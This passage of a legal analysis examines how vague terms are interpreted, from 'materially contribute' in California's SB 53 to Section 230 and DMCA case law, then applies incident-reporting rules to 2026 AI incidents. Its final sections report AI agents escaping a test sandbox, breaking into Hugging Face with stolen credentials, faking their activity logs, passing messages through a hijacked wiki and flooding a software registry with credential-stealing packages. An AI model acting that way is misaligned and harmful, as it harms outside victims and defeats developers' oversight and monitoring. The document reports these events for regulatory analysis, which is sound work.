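| Raised probability | Excluded | Yes | Yes | Only if the second made success likelier |

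The substantial-factor reading, with older tools as the point of comparison, seems the best fit for California. It gives "materially" a meaning of its own, it follows the committee's explanation, and the state's judges apply the test regularly. But the Act calls for liberal construction, and a judge who saw SB 53 mainly as a disclosure law might prefer the lower *Bonnington* threshold. The raised-probability reading fits the text poorly because the definition already begins with "risk", so this reading would make it a risk of increasing a risk.

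### Definitions inside the safety frameworks

Large developers have to interpret "materially contribute" before a court does, because their frameworks must describe how they set thresholds for deciding whether a model "could pose a catastrophic risk". Their transparency reports must summarise the resulting assessments, and they normally send Cal OES a summary of the risks from internal use every three months. A developer whose threshold covers only help for novices has in effect decided that saving an expert three months of work is not a material contribution.

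When the legislature passed SB 53, OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntary frameworks with different thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 rated a model "High" for biological and chemical risk if it meaningfully helped novices create known threats, beyond what they could do with the tools of 2021. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as revised in May 2025, set its first threshold at a model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain biological or chemical weapons and use them.

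Both thresholds depend on a comparison with what people could do otherwise, so they are closer to the but-for and raised-probability readings than to *Bonnington*. OpenAI chose a baseline year from before chatbots became common, which is consistent with SB 53, which does not count other foundation models as public sources. Anthropic compared people using its models with people who had only the internet. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported that participants planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored 25% on average with the internet alone and 63% with the model. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached its threshold, so it applied stricter safeguards. The average score with the model was about two and a half times as high, but it does not measure the chance of a successful attack, and SB 53 does not specify whether an increase of that size is material.

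The frameworks differed more on the expert. Anthropic's next threshold covered substantial help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, including "substantially accelerating existing processes". A one-third saving might count there, though only for a state's programme. OpenAI's next category covered experts developing dangerous new threats, or a model doing the whole job without people, so the same saving on a known weapon apparently would not have qualified. OpenAI went further on cyberattacks, with a formal threshold for models that could automate them, while Anthropic was still studying whether to adopt one.

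OpenAI also reserved "severe harm" for thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, far above SB 53's figures. A company could follow such a framework without ever assessing a risk of 60 deaths, and would then need a separate assessment to meet the Act.

California has little power to correct a poor definition. The Act penalizes a large developer for breaking its own framework, but it requires the framework only to describe the developer's approach to thresholds, and doesn't require the thresholds to be good. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. That exception would probably protect both a company that adopts the but-for reading and announces that its model poses no catastrophic risk, and a competitor that adopts the *Bonnington* reading and announces that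 a similar model does.

New York requires developers to describe their approach "in detail", which gives its attorney general slightly more basis for challenging a vague threshold. Starting in 2028, auditors in Illinois will see unredacted material and report whether the company has substantially complied, according to the Illinois General Assembly text. They may be the first outsiders with a legal reason to examine how a developer interprets "materially contribute", although their task is to check compliance, not to define the term.

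LawAI has recommended that California make developers report any death, serious injury or substantial property damage to which a model "materially contributes" in one of the catastrophic-risk categories. Disputes about causation should be very rare when the threshold is more than 50 casualties, but they could be routine if developers must report a single injury. The proposal doesn't define the phrase.

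## How courts filled in early internet law

Regulators could interpret Dodd-Frank's vague terms, but no regulator has filled that role for Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which largely determines when American websites are liable for what their users post. In 2020 the Trump administration asked the Federal Communications Commission to clarify the law by regulation. The commission's chairman announced that it would, then dropped the plan in January 2021. Judges have therefore done nearly all the interpreting, in individual lawsuits.

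*Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* bars anyone from treating a website as the "publisher or speaker" of information from another "information content provider". It defines such a provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of information online. A site that helps develop a post therefore loses its protection for that post. But Congress did not define "development". The word could mean writing the post or merely supplying the form on which a user writes it, and "in part" suggests that a small share is enough.

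### Zeran and the word "publisher"

The first appeals court to interpret Section 230 had to decide what "publisher" meant. In April 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone advertised T-shirts with offensive slogans about the attack on an AOL bulletin board. The advertisement told buyers to call Kenneth Zeran in Seattle, who had nothing to do with it. Zeran couldn't change his number because he ran his business from home. He complained to AOL repeatedly, but new advertisements kept appearing, and within five days he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes.

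In defamation law, a newspaper can be liable for a false statement even if it didn't know it had printed the statement, but a bookseller is liable only for statements it knew about. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), Zeran argued that Section 230 protected websites only from the newspaper's kind of liability, and that AOL knew about the posts because he had told it. The Fourth Circuit ruled against him, reasoning that a distributor such as a bookseller is one type of publisher, so Section 230 protected AOL even if it knew about the posts.

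They also reasoned that if complaints made a website liable, the site would have to investigate each one and make a quick legal judgment. It would risk a lawsuit only by leaving a post up, so it would delete lawful posts too. Anyone who disliked a post could trigger this just by complaining.

This reasoning is more convincing than the argument from the text. Congress was responding to a New York ruling that had treated the online service Prodigy as a publisher because it screened its users' messages, and it could have reversed that ruling without changing the bookseller's rule. An early critique, FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL*, argued that the Fourth Circuit was wrong on every ground it gave, and Justice Clarence Thomas raised a similar textual objection in 2020. Other courts followed *Zeran* anyway. In 2001, Florida's Supreme Court relied on it in *Doe v. AOL*, voting four to three to reject a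 mother's claim that AOL had let a man use its chat rooms to market images of her son's abuse.

After *Zeran*, telling a website about a harmful post was no longer enough to make it liable, so plaintiffs had a strong reason to argue instead that the site had helped develop the post.

### Roommates.com: a menu and a text box

Roommates.com matched people who had a spare room with people who wanted one. To join, subscribers had to choose answers from menus about their sex, their sexual orientation and whether children would live with them. They also used menus to state their roommate preferences on the same points, and could write whatever they liked in a box headed "Additional Comments". Two fair housing groups in California sued, arguing that the site broke housing discrimination laws.

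The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* in 2008 by eight votes to three. The majority reasoned that "development" could not cover every kind of help, because a search engine helps produce whatever its users find. It held that a site develops unlawful content only if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality of the conduct" (quoted in internetcases' *Sixth Circuit holds thedirty.com entitled to Section 230 immunity*).

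Suppose a subscriber with a spare room doesn't want children in the flat. The site asks whether she will accept children, and she can't join until she picks one of the two answers it wrote. It then shows her choice on her profile. Without the question, she might never have mentioned children. If she types "no kids, please" in the comments box, the site has supplied only a blank space, where she could have written anything.

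The Ninth Circuit held that the site could be liable for the answer a user picked from its menu but not for the comment a user wrote, though both would equally discourage a parent looking for a room. The test depends on who supplied the part that makes the statement unlawful, not on the harm or how far the site spread the statement. In SB 53, "materially contribute" instead concerns a share in causing deaths or damage.

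The table applies the test to other designs. The examples about editing come from the opinion itself.

| What the site does | What it adds to the unlawful part | Protected? |
|---|---|---|
| Requires an answer about children | The question, the possible answers and the compulsion | No |
| Hides listings according to those answers | The discriminatory sorting | No |
| Offers a blank comments box | Nothing | Yes |
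| Corrects the spelling in a defamatory post | Nothing | Yes |
| Deletes "not" from "he did not steal the artwork" | The false accusation | No |
| Offers the same menu but lets users skip it | The question and the answers | The court did not decide |

A website can use multiple-choice menus without losing protection. In 2003 the same court protected a dating site where a prankster had created a false profile of an actress, partly from multiple-choice answers. The *Roommates* majority still agreed with that result because the site's questions did not make the profile false.

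The fair housing groups lost after more than eight years of litigation. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommate.com, LLC* (2012), the Ninth Circuit held that housing discrimination law does not apply to the choice of a roommate, so the menu answers had been lawful all along. The definition of "development" from earlier in the case remained in force.

### Other courts adopt the test

The Sixth Circuit adopted the material contribution test in *Jones v. Dirty World* (2014). Sarah Jones had won more than $300,000 from a gossip site over users' posts about her, according to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog. The site's operator chose which submissions to publish and added his own remarks. The trial court had held that a site loses its protection by "encouraging" unlawful posts, and had cited this site's suggestive name and choice of material (Proskauer 2014).

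The appeals court threw out the verdict. It held that a material contribution means "being responsible for what makes the displayed content allegedly unlawful", and that choosing to publish a defamatory post does not make the post defamatory. The operator could have been liable for his own defamatory remarks, but Jones had not sued over those.

Courts still disagree about when encouraging content forfeits immunity. In 2009 the Tenth Circuit ruled against a company that sold private telephone records, because the company had specifically encouraged what was offensive about the content. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, describes a court that would deny immunity to anyone who "contributes to and shapes" a post. That test would probably have denied immunity to the gossip site's operator. Goldman, a law professor, calls this exception illogical.

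The Supreme Court had a chance to settle such differences in a case about the 2015 terrorist attacks in Paris. The family of one victim, Nohemi Gonzalez, sued Google because YouTube had shown users ISIS videos. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit held that YouTube's recommendations had not materially contributed to what was unlawful about the videos, according to the summary in Hall Approved's *Reynaldo Gonzalez v. Google LLC*. The Supreme Court agreed to review how the Ninth Circuit had applied Section 230, and heard argument.

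In *Gonzalez v. Google LLC* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court declined to decide what "development" means in Section 230. In a three-page unsigned opinion, the justices said the family's claim appeared to fail however Section 230 was read, because they had rejected a nearly identical claim against Twitter the same day. They vacated the Ninth Circuit's judgment and sent the case back. Courts normally avoid questions that would not change the result, but this left "development" without an authoritative reading 27 years after the law passed. A regulator could have addressed the question without waiting for a suitable case.

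In 2024 the Third Circuit held that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own speech, which Section 230 does not cover. The suit concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after trying a "blackout challenge" that the app had shown her. Whether a platform loses Section 230 protection by recommending a post now depends partly on where the plaintiff sues.

A ruling in August 2026 may slow the courts further. In *California v. Meta*, the Ninth Circuit held that a company cannot immediately appeal when a trial judge refuses to apply Section 230 (Cope, *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, 2026). Cope, who works for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, objects to the cost of fighting such cases to the end. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) argues that early dismissal was the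 law's main value. Under the ruling, a trial judge's mistaken view of "development" can also stand for years before an appeals court reviews it, or permanently if the parties settle.

### "Development" by generative AI

Section 230 protects a site from liability for information that *another* provider supplied. When a chatbot writes a paragraph, it's hard to identify the other provider. At the *Gonzalez* argument, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the law would not protect such output because it "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content" (GZERO Media). He was drawing on the statute's list of what protected software may do. Character.AI did not raise Section 230 when a family sued it over its chatbot, and someone Fortune (2025) interviewed took this as a sign that companies doubt the defence would work.

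The most detailed rulings concern advertisements. On 24 March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, ruled on two suits by people who said that scam advertisements on Facebook had led them to buy nearly worthless Chinese shares. In *Bouck v. Meta* the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's advertising software had used AI to generate some of the false text and images. Seeborg refused to dismiss the suit under Section 230. He wrote that the tool would not have produced the words without the scammers, "but that language is still the creation of Meta".

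The plaintiffs in *Suddeth v. Meta* complained only that Facebook's algorithms had spread the advertisements. Judge Seeborg dismissed their case because only the scammers had written the false content.

*Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, reads *Bouck* as implying that Section 230 may not cover anything new that a model writes. It is harder to say whether Section 230 applies when a scammer types "earn 30% a week, guaranteed" and the software turns it into three polished paragraphs that make the same promise. Under the *Jones* reading, Meta could argue that it added only style to a promise that was already false. The counterargument is that a false promise defrauds people by persuading them, so making it more persuasive adds to what makes it unlawful. *Bouck* leans towards the counterargument, but Seeborg decided only whether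 the alleged facts, if true, would defeat the defence.

He never had to find out whether they were, because in June he dismissed *Bouck* under a 1998 federal statute that blocks many state-law class actions over false statements about securities. The plaintiffs had escaped Section 230 by arguing that Meta had helped to write the false statements, but that argument brought their suit within the 1998 statute. Another judge dismissed two similar suits in July.

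A company does not lose immunity just by using AI. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes that a judge of the same court held in 2024 that X kept its immunity when it used AI to moderate posts. Courts seem less willing to grant immunity at the start of a case when the software generates the content, according to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026). Some plaintiffs avoid the word "development" and sue over how a company designed its product. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reports that such claims have sometimes proceeded.

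### "Repeat infringer" and "expeditiously"

Section 230 does not apply to copyright, so Congress wrote separate protection for internet companies in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. A company that hosts users' files avoids damages for their infringements if it meets several conditions. After a valid notice, it must act "expeditiously" to remove the material. It must also have "reasonably implemented" a policy of closing the accounts of "repeat infringers" in "appropriate circumstances". The Act defines none of these terms.

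Congress deliberately left "expeditiously" undefined because, according to a House committee report, circumstances vary too much for a uniform time limit. When Viacom, a media company, sent YouTube a notice covering about 100,000 videos in 2007, YouTube removed nearly all of them by the next business day, and a court found this fast enough. Another court accepted the three and a half weeks Vimeo took to remove about 170 videos. These rulings are reassuring for a company that has been reasonably quick, but they don't set an outer limit. Congress later set a specific limit in the Take It Down Act of 2025, which gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images posted without the subject's consent.

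The phrase "repeat infringer" caused more trouble. Cox, a large internet provider, argued that it meant someone a court had found liable more than once. Hardly anyone would meet that description. The Fourth Circuit rejected Cox's reading in 2018, holding that someone who infringes repeatedly is a repeat infringer with or without a judgment. The same year, the Ninth Circuit considered Motherless, a pornography site where users had uploaded 33 clips from a studio's films. The site's owner had no written policy and decided himself whose accounts to close. National Law Review's *Pornography Dispute Sheds Light on DMCA Safe Harbor Defense* reports that the site kept its safe harbor protection, although one judge dissented.

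Cox had a 13-step policy on paper that began with warnings. In 2013 and 2014, record companies sent it more than 163,000 infringement notices. In that time it closed 32 accounts for repeat infringement and hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. The Fourth Circuit therefore held that Cox had not reasonably implemented its policy and could not rely on the Act. For the wide range of cases between Motherless and Cox, nobody knows how many accounts a provider must close.

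### Cox v. Sony

Losing the Act's protection does not make a company liable. The copyright owner must still show that the company is responsible for its users' infringement, and the Copyright Act does not expressly cover that kind of responsibility. Courts had to invent the rules, as Ochoa recounts in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*. Under the usual formula, which the Second Circuit set out in 1971, a person who knows of an infringement and "induces, causes or materially contributes to" it is liable.

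In 1984 the Supreme Court held that Sony could sell video recorders because they were capable of substantial lawful use. Ochoa, a law professor, points out that the opinion words this test three different ways in three consecutive sentences. In *Grokster* (2005), the Court held that file-sharing companies are liable if they promote infringement. Appeals courts kept using the 1971 formula alongside these rulings. In the Ninth Circuit, an online service could be liable if it knew of specific infringing material and failed to take simple steps against it.

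A jury applied this law to Cox and awarded Sony and other music companies $1 billion, just under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works. The Fourth Circuit upheld contributory liability but ordered a new trial on damages. On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court reversed by a vote of nine to nothing, according to SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Justice Thomas, writing for a majority of seven, held that a service provider is liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement, and that continuing to serve known infringers is not enough to show intent. A copyright owner can show intent only by proving that the provider induced the infringement or sold a service tailored to it.

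The old formula had guided courts for more than fifty years, and the majority set it aside in ten pages without discussing the cases that had applied it. Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed that Cox should win but would have kept liability for those who knowingly and intentionally help an infringer. They also objected that the ruling made the 1998 protection obsolete. As National Law Review summarises the point, an internet provider that faces no realistic liability has no reason to close repeat infringers' accounts. Ochoa notes that companies that host files still have a reason to follow the Act, because they can be liable on other grounds that don't require intent.

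In *Getting Online Copyright Right* (2026), Cotropia and Gibson criticise the Court's reasoning in Cox v. Sony but defend the clear standard it produced. Ochoa also counts clarity among the ruling's few benefits. That clarity may not last. Six days after the decision, a California court allowed a photographer to sue Twitter, now X, which he said had ignored more than 100 notices. According to Frankfurt Kurnit, the judge distinguished the case from Cox because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Will Lower Courts Find Ways Around Cox v. Sony?* (2026), notes that the judge knew about the new ruling and applied the 1971 test anyway.

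### Growth, and what victims paid for it

Supporters of Section 230, such as *Reason*, say it made search engines and social media possible. The legal scholar Anupam Chander argued in *How Law Made Silicon Valley* (2014) that light liability helps explain why American companies came to dominate the internet industry. A small forum can't afford to litigate every angry complaint, and courts' broad reading of "publisher" usually let it end a case early.

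The Fourth Circuit thought that liability after notice would be an "impossible burden" for websites, yet the 1998 Act put American sites under a version of that system for copyright, and YouTube grew under it. A notice system is therefore workable, at least for a large company, but it is less clear that small ones can bear it. The video site Veoh won its copyright case against Universal Music in the trial court but went bankrupt in 2010, before the appeals court upheld the ruling. Its founder blamed the litigation.

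The comparison also shows the limits of leaving such choices to judges. Under the copyright system Congress designed, complainants must identify the material and can be liable for knowingly misrepresenting it, and users can object to a removal. The judges in *Zeran* could not create such safeguards. They had to choose between full immunity and the bookseller's rule without safeguards, because those were the readings the parties had argued.

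The harm fell on people such as Zeran, who also lost a suit against a radio station that had read out one of the advertisements. The Fourth Circuit had said that the original culprit would not escape accountability, but this did not help Zeran because nobody identified the person who posted the advertisements. In a later case, a man's former boyfriend used fake profiles on the dating app Grindr to send more than a thousand strangers to the man's home and workplace. The man complained to Grindr many times, but in 2019 a court held that Section 230 barred most of his claims.

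Still, the number of cases that Section 230 ended overstates what victims lost, because many would have failed without it. Gonzalez's family appeared to have no claim against Google, and the *Bouck* plaintiffs got past Section 230 only to lose on other grounds. According to *Section 230* (Brannon and Holmes, 2024), a Congressional Research Service report, the First Amendment would probably protect websites from some claims even if Congress repealed the law, though from fewer than Section 230 does. Zeran and the man on Grindr had stronger cases than most, since each had told the company exactly what was happening while it could still act.

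Both sides usually claim more than the evidence supports. Broad immunity probably helped small sites survive, but a rule requiring companies to act on specific and serious complaints, with safeguards against false ones, would probably not have stopped the internet from growing. Congress took two decades after *Zeran* to make its main exception to the immunity, a 2018 law on sex trafficking.

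## "Serious incident" and "critical safety incident" in the cases of 2026

California's SB 53 requires AI developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, and the EU AI Act requires them to report a "serious incident" to the AI Office. No court has yet ruled on when a developer must report an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems. A California official concluded that SB 53 did not require a report. OpenAI reported the breach in Europe, although it is unclear whether the Act obliged it to.

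### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from doing so. The models ran in a sandbox, a closed test environment whose only outside connection was a service that fetched software libraries. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets, might hold the answers to the test, and broke in, partly with stolen credentials. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own test.

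Several other facts are legally relevant. Nobody was hurt. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found a board where agents left one another messages. Some agents faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI did not intend to release the internal model that was mainly responsible. It did release GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, on 9 July, while the incident was under way.

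### SB 53's four categories

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Category | Harm required | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or copying them | Death or bodily injury | Nobody was hurt |
| A catastrophic risk comes about | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Far below the threshold |
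| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | None, but it must show "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Arguable |

Three of the four categories apply only after harm has happened. As LawAI points out, a foreign state could steal a frontier model's weights and the developer would often not have to report it. LawAI describes the required harm as physical, which is nearly right, but SB 53 defines "property" to include intangible property, so a cyberattack that wiped out $1 billion worth of data might qualify without hurting anyone.

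KQED's summary of the law leaves out the deception category, which is the only one that could cover the breach. By faking their logs, the agents interfered with records that OpenAI could use to monitor them. The category does not apply to "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and KQED assumes that this exempts OpenAI's test. The exemption is probably narrower, because "this behavior" means deceiving the developer, and OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking.

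The harder question is whether the deception showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to get the answers to a test, that nothing they did made mass deaths or $1 billion in damage more likely, and that it had removed the safeguards its released models have. The state could reply that SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and that agents able to attack a real company and hide what they did could do the same to a hospital network. The definition also covers models a developer merely uses or stores.

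SB 53 does not specify the baseline from which the risk must have increased. If the baseline is what the developer believed the risk was before the incident, almost any surprising escape would count. If it is the risk that the model already posed, the breach may have revealed the danger without adding to it. The state has at least as good an argument as OpenAI, but a developer could take either side in good faith. LawAI objects that no developer can make this judgment with confidence.

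The category also applies only to a frontier model, and public data do not confirm that the internal model was one.

The reporting deadlines depend on the same definition. In the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, a developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to tell Cal OES. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes the shorter deadline as covering any accident that poses such a risk. But it covers only critical safety incidents, and three categories of these require that harm has already happened. If an agent were about to disable a hospital's equipment but had not yet hurt anyone, the 24-hour duty would apply only if the agent had also deceived its developer.

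### "Did not meet the threshold"

At a legislative hearing on the breach on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said that it "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. A spokesperson for the agency later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

Nobody disputes the spokesperson's point, but it doesn't explain why this incident fell outside the deception category. Snow's remark also has little formal weight, because Cal OES receives the reports but the attorney general, Rob Bonta, enforces the duty to file them. Bonta has announced his own investigation of the breach. Still, a court would hesitate to penalise a company for not filing a report after the agency that receives them had publicly said none was due. Other developers now have an official reason to read the deception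 category narrowly, though no agency has put that reading through a formal process.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Outsiders cannot easily check, because the public will see only an annual summary of reports with the companies' names removed. Developers and members of the public can send these reports through a confidential portal, which Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to.

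Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that the earlier bill would have covered the breach. He may well be right. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt, when a covered model acted autonomously without a user's request or a developer's technical controls failed critically, as long as the incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the breach "demonstrably" increased that risk and whether the internal model met the bill's compute and cost tests.

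New York's RAISE Act originally contained a very similar list. Amendments in March 2026, four months before the Hugging Face breach, replaced it with California's. Fischer and Presta note that New York and Illinois now use essentially the same definition as California, with a 72-hour deadline, and that no AI breakout so far has clearly met it. When those laws take effect in January 2027, a company could therefore have a shorter reporting deadline but still not have to report a similar breakout.

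### What came of the governor's order

Governor Newsom's office responded to criticism by telling Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". Adding new categories of incident would require another law, because Cal OES has no power to add them.

California's Executive Order N-9-26 directed the Government Operations Agency to consider, among other changes, a definition of critical safety incident that would include "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The new definition was to cover the incidents that large developers had recently reported. That is a sensible minimum, but a definition based on past incidents may miss the next one, especially if it involves something other than hacking.

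Two days after the order's 16 November deadline, the Governor of California announced the recommendations, which include expanding incident reporting and letting the state order a shutdown in an emergency. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). An urgency bill, which needs two-thirds of each house, could take effect as soon as the governor signs it. A repeat of the Hugging Face breach before new legislation takes effect would raise the same questions.

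### A European definition written for finished products

The EU duty also depends on a single definition, though it has no compute threshold of its own. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, a company whose model has systemic risk must send the AI Office "relevant information about serious incidents" without undue delay. The Act defines "serious incident" only for AI systems, the products that companies build from models. LawAI explains that the legislature did not adapt the definition when it added the rules on models.

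An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Nobody died in the Hugging Face breach, and the company is not critical infrastructure under EU law. The fundamental rights outcome would be easier to argue if the agents had taken customers' personal data, but no public evidence suggests a breach serious enough to qualify. The remaining outcome is harm to property.

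LawAI reports that lawyers appear to understand "property" in this definition as physical. The EU's 2024 directive on product liability supports that reading, because it lists the destruction or corruption of data separately from damage to property, which would be unnecessary if property already included data. "Property" could still include data and computer systems, since EU law does not always limit the word to physical objects. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, for example, protects intellectual property as part of the right to property. But even if data counted, the agents apparently copied information and did not destroy it. On the ordinary meaning of the Act, OpenAI probably had nothing to report.

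The Commission's July 2025 guidelines take a wider view. Paragraph 103 includes "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure", such as theft of a model's parameters and cyberattacks. This wording fits an attack *on* a model better than an attack *by* one. LawAI answers that the guidelines also mention "(self-)exfiltration", meaning that a model copies itself out, so the Commission must also have had acts by models in mind. This answer is only partly convincing, because the model is still what is stolen when it exfiltrates itself.

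The code of practice is clearer. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach if their model's involvement "directly or indirectly" led to it, which plainly covers a model that attacks someone else. Neither the guidelines nor the code binds courts, so a court could reject the Commission's reading, but it would have good reason to accept that reading. The reporting duty exists so that the AI Office learns about risks that only the developer can see. A definition that misses most cyberattacks would defeat that purpose for the models most likely to carry them out.

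Neither text settles when a breach is serious. LawAI points to features of the Hugging Face case that show how worrying the models' behaviour was, such as the number of agents, the way they escaped isolation and the false transcripts. A security team would more often grade a breach by what the attacker reached and how much it harmed the victim. The two approaches agree on Hugging Face, but would differ on a sophisticated attack that did no harm or a crude one that did great harm. The EU's main cybersecurity directive, NIS2, treats an incident as significant if it caused, or could have caused, severe disruption or financial loss to the affected company. The AI Office could borrow that test, which would also cover some near misses.

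The code's deadlines for a first report depend on the kind of harm.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The time limit starts when the signatory learns that its model was involved. This suits a company that has to investigate to find out, as OpenAI did after Hugging Face found the intruders. But a company with poor monitoring may never find out, so the time limit would never start.

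### Models never placed on the market

The Act mostly regulates models that a provider has placed on the EU market, and it exempts research, testing and development before that point. Lawyers quoted in the press say that the exemption puts laboratory tests beyond the AI Office's reach (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). On that view, the Act did not cover the internal model that led the attack on Hugging Face.

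The exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", a phrase the Act uses for deliberate trials of a system outside the laboratory to gather data on how it performs in its intended use. The agents did attack a live company, but an accidental escape fits that description badly.

LawAI's better argument relies on GPT-5.6 Sol. A serious incident need only result "indirectly" from a model, so Sol's involvement could trigger the duty to report even though the internal model did more of the damage. The report would then have to cover the internal model too, because it would hardly contain the "relevant information" without it. Sol went on the market after the incident had begun, which complicates the argument, but the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems after the release. LawAI also mentions that some authors think a model meant for the EU market must comply from the start of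 its development, with enforcement waiting until the launch.

The Act also undermines the broadest version of the research argument, because it requires providers to test their models adversarially. It would be odd to require the tests and then ignore what went wrong in them. But none of these arguments covers a breach involving only internal models that the developer never intends to sell. LawAI suggests extending the duty to such models when they have a substantial impact in the EU, but concedes that the Act may not allow it.

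*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose Claude model attacked three organisations during testing. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies to its requests for information. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. A first European case on that basis would test the research exemption but could end without a decision on what a serious incident is.

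### One company, three incidents

OpenAI's other incidents of 2026 show how differently a single company can treat the same duty.

**Hugging Face.** OpenAI told the AI Office about the breach and published its own account.

According to LawAI, in May 2026 OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. Independent researchers revealed this in September. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the claims about security flaws. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

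For two months, OpenAI's agents used a dormant German-language wiki to pass messages to one another, writing about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered the activity. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, though its leadership had known for weeks, and called it misalignment, meaning that the models had acted in unintended ways. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, a European Commission spokesperson later confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report but would not say when. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the incident. The spokesperson's confirmation is better evidence, but the filing date matters because the EU AI Act requires reports without undue delay.

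Euractiv concludes that OpenAI may be reading the duty rather narrowly, because the only incident it clearly reported was the worst one. LawAI also thinks that unclear wording may partly explain the silence about RubyGems. Other explanations fit the facts too. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion on 16 July, so OpenAI had little to gain by keeping quiet about it, whereas nobody outside the company knew about the RubyGems or wiki incidents at first. The Commission could not fine anyone before 2 August, so a company might have neglected even a clear duty in May.

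An incident in Australia suggests that slow internal procedures also played a part. OpenAI found that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta report that the company waited a month to tell the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised for waiting to finish its investigation before sharing its early findings. The wording of the AI Act can't explain that delay. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it reported the breach to the AI Office.

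The uncertainty over "property" cannot fully explain OpenAI's silence about RubyGems, because the Commission's guidelines and the code had both listed cybersecurity breaches since July 2025, and OpenAI had signed the code. If its lawyers decided that no report was due, they probably relied on the word "serious", the disputed facts or the status of the models. The AI Office could find out by demanding the company's internal assessment from the time. If there was none, the problem lay in detection or internal procedures, and a clearer definition alone would not have fixed it.

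The wiki incident exposes another gap in the code, which ties its deadlines to specific harms. Nobody has shown that the agents stole or damaged anything. The Next Web observes that a model can therefore misbehave in ways nobody intended without triggering a deadline.

### LawAI's observable triggers

In response to Newsom's order, LawAI proposed rewriting SB 53's definition around events that a developer can see. Under its proposal, each of the following would be reportable whether or not anyone was harmed:

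- someone gains unauthorised access to the weights of an unreleased model, or changes or copies them;
- a model circumvents its developer's controls;
- a model carries out a cyberattack autonomously;
- a model damages or disrupts critical infrastructure.

The proposal would also lower the threshold for actual harm in the catastrophic-risk categories to a single death or serious injury.

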